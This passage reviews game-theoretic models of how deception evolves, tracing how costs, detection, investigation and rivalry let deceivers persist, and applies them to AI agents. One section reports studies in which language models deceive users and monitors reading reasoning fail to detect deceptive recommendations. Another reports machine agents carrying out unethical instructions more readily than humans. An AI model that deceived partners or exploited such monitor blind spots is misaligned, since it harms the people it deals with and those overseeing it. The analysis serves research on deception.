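The model suggests that species with more kinds of cooperation should show more deception, since each kind gives deceivers another opportunity. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 primate species. They used reports of deception that the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten had compiled from primate researchers, and added later reports. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* recounts a typical anecdote, in which a young baboon that nobody had attacked gave distress calls near adults holding attractive food.

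Each species received a cooperation score from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for the young of others. The regressions accounted for evolutionary relationships, relative neocortex size and the number of scientific papers about each species. More cooperative species showed more deception, with a coefficient of 0.96 (standard error 0.34) for free-ranging animals and 0.72 (standard error 0.23) when the data included captive ones. Neocortex size, which earlier work had linked to deception, had no significant effect once the analysis included cooperation.

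This evidence supports the model only weakly. The reports are almost all anecdotes, and the score counts only whether a behaviour occurs in a species, not how often. Animals that cooperate more may also interact more, so they would have more chances to deceive and observers would have more chances to notice. The comparison also does not test whether each deceiver does worse when there are more of them, which is what keeps deception stable in the model.

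The primate researchers also defined deception more broadly than it is defined here for AI agents, counting any act likely to mislead another animal to the actor's advantage, whether or not the actor intended this. McNally and Jackson think deliberate deception is probably very rare in other species. They also discuss the biologist Robert Trivers's proposal that people deceive themselves because deliberate lying is mentally demanding and produces telltale signs such as nervousness. Someone who believes their own false claim avoids both problems, but isn't deceiving anyone under the definition used here.

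### Costlier deception on a grid

In *Costly hide and seek pays*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) put the same three strategies on a square grid, where each agent plays only with its four neighbours and tends to copy neighbours that earn more. An agent gets 1 from mutual cooperation, 0 from mutual defection, 1 + r from exploiting a cooperator, and −r from being exploited, so a larger r makes the dilemma harsher. Conditional cooperators recognise an honest defector with probability p and then defect too. They never recognise a deceiver, but its disguise reduces its payoff by γ in every game. In McNally and Jackson's terms, q is 1, s is 1 − p, and d is γ.

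If cooperators always recognise honest defectors (p = 1) and deceiving costs less than r, the three strategies beat one another in a circle:

- Cooperators beat honest defectors, because they refuse to cooperate with them but still cooperate with each other.
- Deceivers beat cooperators, because they receive cooperation and return none.
- Honest defectors beat deceivers, because neither gets anything from the other and only the deceivers pay for a disguise.

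On the grid, the three strategies replace one another in travelling waves, and none dies out. The researchers ran simulations with r = 0.3 and gradually raised the cost of deceiving. Over part of the range, the share of deceivers rose with the cost, and it began to fall only after the honest defectors had disappeared. Beyond a cost of about 0.4, the deceivers disappeared too and only cooperators remained.

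To see how a strategy can benefit from a handicap, consider the mixture at which all three strategies earn the same when agents meet at random and p = 1. Setting the payoffs equal gives these shares:

- cooperators: γ / (1 + r)
- deceivers: γ / (r(1 + r))
- honest defectors: 1 − γ / r

With r = 0.3, raising the cost of deceiving, γ, from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the deceivers' share from 26% to 51% and cuts the honest defectors' share from 67% to 33%. The higher cost makes deceivers worse at displacing cooperators. The surviving cooperators then displace more of the honest defectors that would otherwise have displaced deceivers.

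A randomly mixing population would not stay at these shares, because small deviations from them grow. This agrees with McNally and Jackson's finding that deceivers cannot persist in such a population when q is constant. On the grid, local interaction maintains all three strategies, as improving detection does in their model. The shares on the grid differ from those in the formulas, but changing the cost shifts both in the same direction.

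Better detection can have equally indirect effects. With r = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, honest defectors take over when p is low. At somewhat higher p, cooperators survive alongside them in compact clusters, and at still higher p, deceivers appear too. Just above that point, raising p increases the share of honest defectors, because they can displace the deceivers. As p rises further, deceivers replace honest defectors, and the share of cooperators barely changes.

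In the harsher dilemma with r = 0.7, better detection can help deceivers survive. At intermediate values of p, there are enough honest defectors to eliminate the deceivers, and the cooperators then eliminate the honest defectors, leaving only cooperators. At higher values, honest defectors are too rare to eliminate the deceivers, who persist among the cooperators.

"Detection" here means recognising agents that make no attempt to hide. Szolnoki and Perc's result suggests that screening out only the obvious defectors may just change which kind of defector the cooperators face. It is not an argument against better lie detection because, as they point out, the cost of deceiving would simply be a disadvantage if cooperators could also see through deceivers.

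*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer grid model that separates the cost of deceiving from the cost of reasoning. Agents either send a free signal of cooperative intent or stay silent, then respond to the other agent's signal or silence. Six of the eight resulting strategies have a reasoning cost, including one that signals cooperation and always defects, and one that signals and cooperates only with agents that signal. The two simplest strategies, signalling and always cooperating or staying silent and always defecting, have no cost.

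At r = 0.2, false signallers did well when the reasoning cost was 0.1, and cooperation was low. At a cost of 0.18, they died out and cooperation recovered. But cooperation was also higher at 0.02 than at 0.1, because many kinds of conditional strategy survived together. So lowering the reasoning cost does not simply help deceivers, because it also lowers the cost of being selective for their potential victims.

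### When the ability to deceive evolves

In these models, each deceiver has a fixed strategy and a fixed chance of success. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) instead lets both agents' skill at deceiving and their preferences over outcomes evolve. An agent's preferences determine how it plays, but only its real payoffs determine whether its type spreads. An agent can therefore prefer to cooperate with a cooperative partner even though defecting would give it a higher payoff.

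Each agent has a *cognitive level*, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An agent's level n reduces its payoff by kₙ, which is zero for level 1 and rises with n. When two agents of different levels meet, the higher one deceives the lower one with some probability. The deceiver then knows the victim's preferences and can make it believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim plays its best response to this false belief. If neither agent is deceived, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences.

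Heller and Mohlin look for populations that no small group of newcomers can outperform. Their argument below applies to most games, including the standard prisoner's dilemma.

1. Agents of the highest level must get the best joint result when they meet each other. Otherwise, newcomers of the same level could use a version of the secret handshake, behaving like the established agents towards everyone else and cooperating among themselves.
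2. All other pairs must get the best joint result too. If agents did better with their own type than with another type, any type that became slightly more common would earn more and keep growing.
3. If everyone cooperates, a higher cognitive level brings no benefit, so agents that don't pay for one do better. Everyone must therefore be at level 1.
4. That leaves one candidate for stability, a population of unsophisticated cooperators. It survives only if a newcomer cannot profit by acquiring the skill to deceive.

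Let g be the most an agent can gain by deviating when everyone else plays the efficient action, which in the prisoner's dilemma is T − R. Let qₙ be the probability that an agent of level n deceives one of level 1. A newcomer of level n that defects when its deception succeeds and cooperates when it fails gains qₙg on average, at a cost of kₙ. It does better than the cooperators if g > kₙ / qₙ. This ratio is the cost per successful deception, and its smallest value over all levels above 1 is the *effective cost of deception*. The main theorem is that an efficient outcome is stable if g is no greater than the effective cost, and unstable if g is greater.

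The theorem also requires a *punishment action*, which guarantees that the opponent gets less than the efficient payoff. Defecting is such an action in the prisoner's dilemma. The cooperators in the stable population punish any agent whose uncooperative preferences they can see, so they are conditional cooperators too.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose the levels have the following costs and success rates.

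| Level | Cost | Chance of deceiving a level-1 agent | Cost per success | Payoff among cooperators | Payoff if all costs halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 50% | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 80% | 3.25 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The effective cost of deception is 2.4, which exceeds 2, so no level of skill earns a newcomer as much as the 3 points that cooperators earn, and cooperation is stable. If all the costs halve, the effective cost falls to 1.2. All three levels then earn more than 3, and cooperation is unstable. Raising the temptation from 5 to 6 would also destabilise it at the original costs, since g would be 3. (Mutual cooperation would then only match the total of 6 that one defector and one cooperator earn together, so a temptation of 5.5, which makes g equal to 2.5, is a cleaner example.)

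If cooperation is unstable in the prisoner's dilemma, no other outcome is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population then cycles endlessly between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperates, and periods when agents of different levels coexist and often defect. Deception would keep returning but never become a stable convention.

Other games do allow stable deception. In rock-paper-scissors, agents of different levels can coexist because the more skilled agents' gains from exploiting the others exactly offset the cost of their skill. In one of the paper's examples, almost every agent incurs a cost of 1 for the ability to deceive, few victims are left, and all agents end up close to the worst possible payoff. Chicken, which biologists call Hawk-Dove, also has stable populations in which higher-level agents exploit lower-level ones and their higher costs offset the gain,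 provided that agents' preferences can depend on their opponent's type.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an effective cost of deception above g is enough to keep cooperation stable only if agents always observe their partner's preferences in matches without deception. If there is any chance that an agent fails to observe them, cooperation is unstable, however high the cost.

### Comparing the assumptions

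| | McNally and Jackson | Szolnoki and Perc | Heller and Mohlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who meets whom | Anyone, at random | Four neighbours | Anyone, at random |
| Can deception fail? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What a deceiver does if it fails | Defects anyway | Does not arise | Can cooperate |
| What the cost pays for | Hiding each round | A perfect disguise in each game | A general level of skill |
| Can deceivers persist in a prisoner's dilemma? | Yes, if deception works less well when common and its cost is moderate | Yes, often in cycles | Not in a stable state |

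Whether a deceiver can invade depends heavily on what it does when deception fails. McNally and Jackson's deceiver defects even when its partner detects the deception, so it loses the benefits of mutual cooperation. With their values again and a cooperation cost of 0.5, it can invade at q = 0.8 only if deceiving costs less than 0.26, and it cannot invade at q = 0.5. A deceiver like Heller and Mohlin's would cooperate whenever its deception failed. It would save the 0.5 only when deception succeeded and would otherwise earn as much as the cooperators, so it could invade if deceiving cost less than 0.4 at q = 0.8 or less than 0.25 at q = 0.5. To do this, it must know whether its partner believes it before choosing its action.

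The flexible deceiver seems the better model for language-model agents that exchange messages before acting, because they can look for signs of belief in a partner's replies. McNally and Jackson's version better fits programs with a fixed strategy that cannot tell whether they have been believed. The grid best suits agents that deal with the same few neighbours and adopt whatever works nearby, though its assumption that deceivers are perfectly disguised is hard to defend for any real system.

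In all three models, strategies also spread based only on the agents' own payoffs. An agent that wants to finish ahead of its opponent could find deception worthwhile at costs above these thresholds.

### What deceiving costs software

Mental effort is part of the cost of lying for people, and language models may have a counterpart. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, had three models answer 210 multiple-choice questions while playing a truth-teller, a liar or someone indifferent to the truth. All three generated more reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working towards an answer, when told to lie than when told to be truthful.

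This does not show that suppressing the truth causes the extra reasoning. The researchers had expected the indifferent role to need the least reasoning, since it doesn't require working out the truth, but it also took more than telling the truth. Perhaps any unusual instruction makes the models reason for longer. The models were also following an instruction to give wrong answers, with nobody to convince and no story to keep consistent. In any case, a few extra tokens cost little compared with what an agent might gain by deceiving a partner in a valuable transaction.

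Deceivers may instead do worse because deception is hard to keep up. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models what to do in everyday dilemmas where honesty had a downside, such as correcting a manager who praises you for a colleague's work. Rewording the question, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the model's internal activity reversed deceptive recommendations much more often than honest ones. An agent with this tendency might abandon a false story halfway through a long negotiation. In the mathematical models above, that would lower q, the chance that deception succeeds, more than it would raise d.

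The same experiments also suggest that deception is hard to detect from a model's reasoning. Another model read the reasoning with the final decision removed. It correctly identified reasoning that led to an honest recommendation about 97% of the time, but did no better than chance (about 53%) with reasoning that led to a deceptive one. However, these were recommendations to a user, not attempts to mislead an opponent, and training an agent to win by deceiving could change both results.

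Reluctance also deters people from deceiving, but it may not deter software. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which machine agents were substantially more likely than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions. Training a model to refuse could replace some of this reluctance, but only in agents whose developers want them to refuse.

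The cost of acquiring the skill probably matters even less. Heller and Mohlin justify their cost partly by the effort that deception takes away from learning other things. But a language model acquires most of the skills it needs to deceive, such as writing persuasively and anticipating what a reader will infer, during ordinary training. Once one copy can deceive, every other copy can too, so the cost per interaction becomes tiny. If that cost falls below g in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among agents at level 1 is no longer stable.

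The result therefore depends mostly on whether deception becomes less effective as it spreads. Heller and Mohlin assume that it doesn't. They argue that each deceiver tells a different story, so no victim collects enough similar cases to learn from. Software agents could pool their records and compare thousands of conversations, which would support McNally and Jackson's assumption that common deception is easier to spot. But such records are less useful against a deceiver that can generate a new story for every victim. Even if detection improves as deception spreads, cooperators and deceivers remain in a stable mixture in the worked example above only if deceiving costs at least 0.05, a tenth of the cost of cooperating.

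*The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (Hartvigsen, 2026) finds that lying can be stable when it has no cost. Agents on a grid play tit-for-tat by copying the move each opponent says it last made, which may be a lie. Populations that began as an even mix of cooperators and defectors became truthful cooperators if agents initially told the truth at least 75% of the time, and lying defectors if they initially told the truth less than about 70% of the time. The liars averaged 20 points per round, compared with 24 for the truthful cooperators and 8 for defectors in a version without reports.

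The liars score as well as they do because their neighbours keep acting on reports that are almost always false. Each liar exploits its neighbours in half of its games, earning 5 each time, and is exploited in the other half, earning 0. An agent that ignored the reports and always defected would earn 1 instead of 0 against a liar, for a total of 24 instead of 20, and others would copy it.

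## Punishing and investigating deceivers in public goods games

A conditional cooperator can respond to a known defector by defecting too, but this works badly in a public goods game because it also hurts the members who contributed. Groups can fine free-riders instead, but only those they recognise. In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) simulated a society that fines free-riders. They added deceivers that free-ride while passing as contributors, then tried four ways of investigating them.

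The pool in the model stands for shared knowledge. Contributors add true information, open defectors use the pool and add nothing, and deceivers add false information. Under the model's payoffs, false information is no worse than none, which probably understates the damage.

### The game and its strategies

The population has 100 agents, which play in groups of five. A contributor pays 1 into the pool, which triples before the participants share it. On average, each participant receives

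3 × (99 − F − L) / (99 − L)

where F is the number of free-riders, open or disguised, and L is the number of agents that stay out of the game. All participants receive the same amount, so before any fines a free-rider is ahead of a contributor by exactly 1.

An agent that stays out of the game, called a loner, earns 0.3. *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* describes the rock-paper-scissors cycle that this option creates when nobody punishes. Free-riders do best among contributors, loners do best among free-riders, and once most agents stay out, a few contributors can do well again.

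Besides loners, the model has these strategies:

- An *ordinary cooperator* contributes and pays a tax of 0.5 that rewards punishers and investigators.
- An *open defector* contributes nothing and does not hide it.
- A *peer-punisher* contributes and fines each open defector 0.7, at a cost to itself of 0.7 per fine.
- A *pool-punisher* contributes and pays 0.7 before each game towards fining open defectors, even if there are none.
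- A *deceiver* contributes nothing but passes as a cooperator, so neither kind of punisher fines it.
- An *investigator* (the paper says interrogator) contributes, pays 0.5 for each ordinary cooperator or deceiver it checks, and fines the deceivers it exposes 0.8.
- A *peer-hybrid* does the work of both a peer-punisher and an investigator.
- A *pool-hybrid* does the work of both a pool-punisher and an investigator.

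The model multiplies the tax, the fines and the cost of checking by 4/99, the chance that two given agents are in the same group of five. A lone open defector among 99 peer-punishers therefore pays 99 × 0.7 × 4/99 = 2.8 in fines, more than the 1 it saves by not contributing.

Every simulation began with 100 open defectors and ran for 100,000 games. Agents tended to copy others that earned more, and occasionally tried a strategy at random. The researchers ran each game 1,000 times with an imitation strength *s* of 1,000, which they call weak or intermediate, and 1,000 times with unlimited strength, where agents always copy the better earner.

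### What deceiving costs

The cost of deceiving comes from interpersonal deception theory, a psychological account of how people deceive in conversation. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, explains its main claims. Deceiving takes mental effort, or cognitive load. A heavier load makes a deceiver leak more cues that contradict its story, and a skilled communicator copes better with the load and leaks less. The 2021 model turns this into two formulas:

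cognitive load = A × (1 − t) × (1 − k)

leakage = I × (1 − k) × Γ

Here A is the number of agents the deceiver must convince, including other deceivers, which it mistakes for cooperators. Trust, t, is the share of the population that is not openly defecting. The deceiver's communicative skill, k, lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.5 in the main simulations. I is the number of investigators and Γ is the fine for deceiving. The cost of deception is the sum of the two terms above, again multiplied by 4/99. Leakage is an expected fine, which "cost of deception" has not included until now.

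Suppose the population consists of 40 ordinary cooperators, 20 investigators, 20 deceivers and 20 open defectors. Trust is 0.8 and a deceiver has 80 agents to convince, so its cognitive load is 80 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8. Leakage is 20 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8. Together these lower the deceiver's payoff by 16 × 4/99 = 0.65 per game. It saves 1 by not contributing, so it still gains by deceiving. If 20 of the cooperators became investigators, leakage would double and the loss would rise to 0.97, almost cancelling the saving.

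If nobody defects openly, the trust term t is 1 and the cognitive load is zero, however many deceivers there are. Sarkadi and colleagues base this on truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Successful deceivers don't raise suspicion in this model, so deceiving gets harder only as open defectors become more common, whereas in McNally and Jackson's stable mixture it gets harder as deceivers become more common.

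Psychologists also disagree about whether deceiving takes extra effort. According to a rival account, information manipulation theory 2, lying and telling the truth involve the same cognitive load. If so, the only cost of deceiving left in the model is the risk of a fine.

### Six ways to guard the pool

All six games include ordinary cooperators, open defectors and loners. The table gives the long-run average population shares of contributors (every strategy that pays into the pool) and free-riders (open defectors and deceivers). Loners make up the rest.

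| Game | Who guards the pool | Deceivers? | Contributors, s = 1,000 | Free-riders, s = 1,000 | Contributors, unlimited s | Free-riders, unlimited s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peer-punishers and pool-punishers | No | 99.8% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | Peer-punishers and pool-punishers | Yes | 19.3% | 61.8% | 19.5% | 61.8% |
| 3 | Pool-punishers and investigators | Yes | 18.7% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 59.4% |
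| 4 | Peer-punishers and investigators | Yes | 20.2% | 60.1% | 20.3% | 59.9% |
| 5 | Pool-hybrids | Yes | 13.9% | 60.1% | 13.4% | 60.2% |
| 6 | Peer-hybrids | Yes | 27.8% | 49.3% | 77.0% | 15.9% |

In game 1, nearly all the contributors are peer-punishers. Adding deceivers in game 2 ends their dominance. Under the formulas, a lone deceiver among 99 peer-punishers has no cognitive load, because nobody defects openly, and there are no investigators to catch it. It earns 1 more than everyone else by not contributing, so others copy it. Once deceivers are common, the pool is nearly empty and loners do better. The 62% is therefore probably an average over repeated cycles, as in the voluntary game without punishment, and the population may rarely have that mix at any one time.

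Separate investigators don't solve the problem, because they stop only deceivers, while peer-punishers stop only open defectors. With the paper's values, it takes about 36 peer-punishers to make open defection unprofitable and about 62 investigators to make deception unprofitable. Together that is 98 of the 100 agents, and nothing keeps the two groups at those numbers. In game 3, with unlimited imitation strength, investigators reduced the share of deceivers from 29% to 21%, but the share of open defectors rose from 32% to 38%.

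Combining punishment and investigation helps because every hybrid then adds to the losses of both open defectors and deceivers. Among 99 peer-hybrids, a lone open defector loses 2.8 and a lone deceiver loses 1.6, while each saves only 1 by free-riding.

Pool-hybrids impose the same fines but, unlike ordinary cooperators, have to pay 0.7 before every game. According to the paper's formulas, ordinary cooperators earn more than pool-hybrids in every possible population, so they replace the pool-hybrids, leaving no one to impose the fines. Raising the fine for deceiving helped very little, as contributors in game 5 began to recover only when it exceeded 800.

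Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that decentralised regulation works and centralised regulation does not, which seems too strong. Their game adapts a 2010 model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues, in which pool punishment did better than peer punishment when punishers could also fine contributors that did not help pay for punishment. Their 2021 model replaces those fines with a small tax, which removes the main advantage of a central institution.

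### Why the successful case needs perfect imitation

The peer-hybrids' success depends heavily on the imitation strength, although even the weaker setting is very strong. Under the Fermi rule described earlier, with *s* in place of β, an agent with s = 1,000 has a 99.995% probability of copying a neighbour that earns 0.01 more. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* uses a strength equivalent to 10 and calls it typical for simulations on networks. At that strength, the probability for the same payoff gap would be only 52.5%, compared with 50% when payoffs are equal.

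The contributors' share rises from 28% to 77% when strength goes from 1,000 to unlimited. Based on the formulas, this increase seems to come from a tiny payoff difference between peer-hybrids and ordinary cooperators.

1. Suppose one ordinary cooperator appears among 99 peer-hybrids. It pays 0.5 × 4/99 = 0.0202 in tax. Each hybrid pays exactly the same amount to check it, but also receives a 99th of the tax. The hybrids are therefore ahead by about 0.0002.
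2. With unlimited imitation strength, no hybrid copies the cooperator, because it earns less. With s = 1,000, a gap of 0.0002 hardly matters, and a hybrid that compares itself with the cooperator copies it about 45% of the time.
3. Once there are two cooperators, each hybrid has to pay for two checks, while each cooperator still pays one tax. The cooperators are now ahead by about 0.02, and at s = 1,000 this is enough for them to spread almost without fail.
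4. Ordinary cooperators do not fine or investigate anyone, so free-riders can then invade.

The peer-punishers in game 1 do not have this weakness. They lose nothing when there is nobody to fine, so they out-earn a lone cooperator by the full tax of 0.02, and both settings of *s* give the same result. At a strength of 10, they too would have little protection, since agents would choose the better earner only 55% of the time.

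The 77% figure also depends on the tax being almost exactly equal to the cost of a check. If the tax were 0.49 instead of 0.5, a lone cooperator would earn slightly more than the hybrids, and even perfect imitators would copy the cooperator. This agrees with the paper's finding that raising the tax favours peer-hybrids.

The parameter *s* measures how reliably agents act on small payoff differences, not how quickly they learn. Its effect therefore doesn't support Sarkadi and colleagues' interpretation that agents must learn quickly to identify and punish deceivers. A more practical lesson is that contributors who leave the investigating to others can undermine an institution that deters deceivers. Rewarding investigators enough to cover the cost of their checks would help more than making agents better at comparing payoffs.

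### When deceivers are very skilled

The paper reports that deception becomes the evolutionarily stable strategy as communicative skill, k, approaches its maximum of 1, both without investigators (game 2) and with peer-hybrids (game 6). Cognitive load and leakage both contain the factor 1 − k, so both are zero when k is 1. Investigators then never catch anyone, so the size of the fine makes no difference. A deceiver keeps its contribution and earns at least as much as an open defector.

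Deception begins to pay well before that point. A lone deceiver among 99 peer-hybrids pays

99 × (1 − k) × 0.8 × 4/99 = 3.2 × (1 − k)

and is ahead of the hybrids if this comes to less than about 1.03, the hybrid's contribution plus what it spends on checking and fining the deceiver. This happens when k exceeds about 0.68. Larger fines can compensate as long as skill is imperfect. At k = 0.9, for example, a fine of about 2.6 would deter the deceiver.

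However, even perfectly skilled deceivers aren't an ESS as defined earlier. If everyone is a deceiver, the pool is empty, so a newcomer that stays out of the game earns 0.3 while the deceivers earn roughly nothing. An open defector would also do as well as the deceivers, since nobody would punish it. The simulations can show only that deceivers are the most common strategy over a long run. The peer-hybrids in game 6 aren't an ESS either, because a small group of ordinary cooperators can invade.

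In a finite simulation, random exploration strongly affects what looks stable. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* reports that in a related game, runs without exploration typically cycled for a while and then ended with a single strategy. When agents do explore, every strategy keeps reappearing, and a long-run average measures the share of time the population spends near each state.

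### Rules that the modellers fixed

Agents in the model copy a successful deceiver's real strategy, even though its disguise should hide it. An agent that believed the disguise would copy the honest behaviour it thought it saw. *The Social Maintenance of Cooperation through Hypocrisy* (2013) explores this possibility in a public goods game, using a mathematical model, simulations and an online experiment. Hypocrites in the game claim to cooperate while acting selfishly, and others can learn the strategy they profess instead of the one they play, which can help maintain cooperation. Agents that learn from public statements may be misled this way, but agents that can inspect one another's earnings and actions would be harder to mislead.

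Deceivers also avoid the tax that ordinary cooperators pay, although they pass as cooperators. Raising the tax in game 2 therefore penalises honest cooperators, and the paper finds that it promotes deception. Taxing everyone who claims to be a cooperator would remove this effect.

In the public goods model, communicative skill is fixed throughout each simulation, and investigators never improve. *A sheep in wolf's clothing* (2019), which models prey and predators, instead allows both deceit and detection to evolve. Whether and how long an arms race continues depends on how much the deceiver gains and how much the victim loses by ignoring the signal altogether. The public goods model has no counterpart to the victim's loss, because its agents cannot protect themselves by disregarding what others contribute.

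Investigators also never punish an honest agent by mistake. Sarkadi and colleagues describe their earlier work, in which very sceptical agents drew false conclusions from truthful messages. They compare this with Othello, who takes Desdemona's distress at his accusation as proof of her guilt. If investigators sometimes fined honest contributors, contributing would become less attractive, and stricter investigation could reduce cooperation.

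The paper does not fit its deception parameters to data, but suggests calibrating the model against evidence that a few people tell most of the lies. Until someone does this, the percentages are best read as results for one set of parameter values. The statistical tests (p < 0.01) show that the simulated differences are not due to chance, but with 1,000 runs even trivial differences can pass such a test.

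### The digital commons and hybrid societies

Sarkadi and colleagues worry about a *tragedy of the digital commons*, an idea from the philosophers Gian Maria Greco and Luciano Floridi. In the original tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource, such as a pasture, until it is ruined. In the digital version, agents also pollute the shared stock of information with falsehoods, making it less useful to everyone.

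The paper's example of decentralised investigation is Silk Road, an illegal online marketplace. Users could check on its forums whether a seller's earlier descriptions had been accurate, and the site rewarded members for exposing bad sellers. This resembles peer-hybrids in that users did the checking themselves and could be rewarded for it. But Silk Road sellers also had reputations that affected their future sales, and the model doesn't include reputation. Silk Road's success may owe more to repeated dealings than to investigation. The paper also mentions WT.Social, a social network founded by Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia, which encouraged users to remove material that broke its rules.

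One suggestion is that AI agents could act as editors and investigative journalists, matching the skill of deceptive agents and so keeping k effectively below 1. They could also stay in that role regardless of their payoff, like the committed investigators in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*. This would avoid the problem in game 6, where agents stop investigating because ordinary cooperators earn slightly more.

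*Self-Governing Hybrid Societies and Deception* (Sarkadi, 2024) extends this research to societies of people and machines that adapt to one another and make their own rules. It uses simulations of agents with limited ability to adapt to test whether such a society can govern deception and withstand large-scale deceptive attacks. According to *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, the main finding is that cooperation recovers and lasts only if agents allow for possible deception when deciding how much to trust agents they have not met before.

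Under the 2021 formulas, a lone deceiver among 99 peer-punishers has no cognitive load when trust is 1. If the others cut their trust to 0.5 as a precaution, its load would be 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25, which would reduce its payoff by 1.01 per game. That is slightly more than it saves by not contributing, so caution alone would deter it. But the calculation assumes that caution doesn't reduce honest agents' payoffs. In practice, allowing for deception takes effort, and suspicious agents may turn away good partners.

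People may also find it hard to judge how much caution is appropriate. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues ran experiments (N = 675) that simulated hybrid societies with excessively prosocial AI agents. Participants' trust was miscalibrated, which made them worse at choosing partners. Trusting AI agents less in general would not correct this kind of error, because these agents were unusually cooperative.

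Another approach is to change the game so that players gain nothing by lying. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points to strategy-proof mechanisms, which are rules for collective decisions that make truthful reporting each participant's best choice, provided their assumptions hold. A standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, since bidders can't do better by misstating what the item is worth to them. Such rules depend less on catching liars, so they could still work against deceivers whom investigators can't expose.

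## Rivalry: deception when agents want to do better than others

In a second-price auction like the one just described, lying is pointless for bidders who care only about their own profit, but it can benefit those who mainly want to finish ahead of a rival. Suppose an item is worth 10 to one bidder, who knows that a rival will bid 20. If the bidder honestly bids 10, the rival wins and pays 10. If the bidder falsely bids 18, the rival still wins but pays 18. The lie earns the losing bidder nothing and costs the rival an extra 8.

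Such a bidder maximises its *relative payoff*, meaning its own payoff minus its opponent's. This kind of rivalry makes more lies worthwhile and some punishments useless.

### When the victim's loss counts

Suppose that deceiving a partner adds g to the deceiver's payoff but also subtracts θ from it, and lowers the victim's payoff by h. An agent that cares only about its own payoff deceives if g > θ. A rival, which cares about how much better it does than its partner, deceives if g + h > θ. With g = 1, h = 3 and θ = 2, deceiving lowers the deceiver's payoff by 1 and the victim's by 3, so the deceiver gains 2 relative to its victim.

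Rivalry also gives agents a reason to break promises in the Stag Hunt, where they otherwise have none. With the payoffs used earlier, breaking a promise that the partner believes lowers the agent's own payoff from 4 to 3 and the partner's from 4 to 0. If the agent subtracts a fraction w of its partner's payoff from its own, keeping the promise is worth 4 − 4w and breaking it is worth 3, so the agent does better by breaking it whenever w is above a quarter. At w = 1 the dilemma disappears, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give a relative payoff of zero.

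The same reasoning applies to spiteful lies, which harm both sides. In the simulations by Capraro and colleagues, senders learned not to tell them, but a sender that loses 0.1 by lying while the receiver loses 0.5 gains 0.4 relative to the receiver.

The senders in those simulations copied whoever earned more, which sounds like rivalry. In a large population, though, it mostly rewards an agent's own payoff. If one deceiver in a population of N harms one victim, the average payoff of the others falls by only h/(N − 1), so the deceiver beats that average if

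g + h/(N − 1) > θ

With the numbers above, the left side is 4 for two agents, 2.5 for three and 1.75 for five, so harming others at a loss to oneself stops being worthwhile somewhere between three and five agents. A developer who has a handful of agents play one another and selects the best may therefore create rivalry without meaning to.

### Two versions of the Deceiver's Game

In *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, Sarkadi and Lewis (2024) modelled how lies, deception and bullshit (claims made without regard for the truth) evolve in societies of agents. They found that deception became evolutionarily stable when agents cared about doing better than others, but not when they cared only about their own payoffs. Sarkadi, Zhao Song and The Anh Han restate this result in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, which uses the competitive version of the game.

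The game's three strategies are deceiving, telling the truth without checking, and investigating. An agent gains β = 0.5 by deceiving a truth-teller, but loses θ by deceiving and γ = 0.25 by checking. (β and γ had different meanings in earlier models.) Each cell shows the margin by which the row's strategy beats the column's.

| | Deceiver | Truth-teller | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | 0.5 − θ | 0.25 − θ |
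| Truth-teller | θ − 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Investigator | θ − 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

A deceiver gains nothing from an investigator, so the two simply compare what they spent.

These margins do not determine what each agent earns, because a benefit of 0.5 can come from the deceiver's gain and the victim's loss in any proportion. For example, if the deceiver gains 0.3 and the victim loses 0.2, the following payoffs to each agent produce the margins above.

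| | Against a deceiver | Against a truth-teller | Against an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | −θ | 0.3 − θ | −θ |
| Truth-teller | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigator | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

At θ = 0.4, truth-telling earns more than either of the other two strategies against any opponent, so agents that care about their own payoffs end up honest. Rivals with the same costs don't, because a deceiver that meets a truth-teller loses 0.1 while the truth-teller loses 0.2, which leaves the deceiver ahead.

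This agrees with Sarkadi and Lewis's finding, but that finding can't hold for every game. At θ = 0.1, a lone deceiver among truth-tellers earns 0.2, while they earn about 0. Once everyone deceives, each deceiver earns −0.1, and a newcomer would earn −0.2 by telling the truth or −0.25 by investigating. Deception is therefore an ESS for both kinds of agent. McNally and Jackson's deceivers also persisted, alongside cooperators, where only own payoffs mattered. It seems safer to conclude that rivalry lets deception survive at higher costs.

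The competitive version also does not show how wasteful deception can be. When two deceivers meet, both lose θ and gain nothing, but neither does better than the other, so their meeting scores 0. On this measure, a society of deceivers does as well as a society of truth-tellers.

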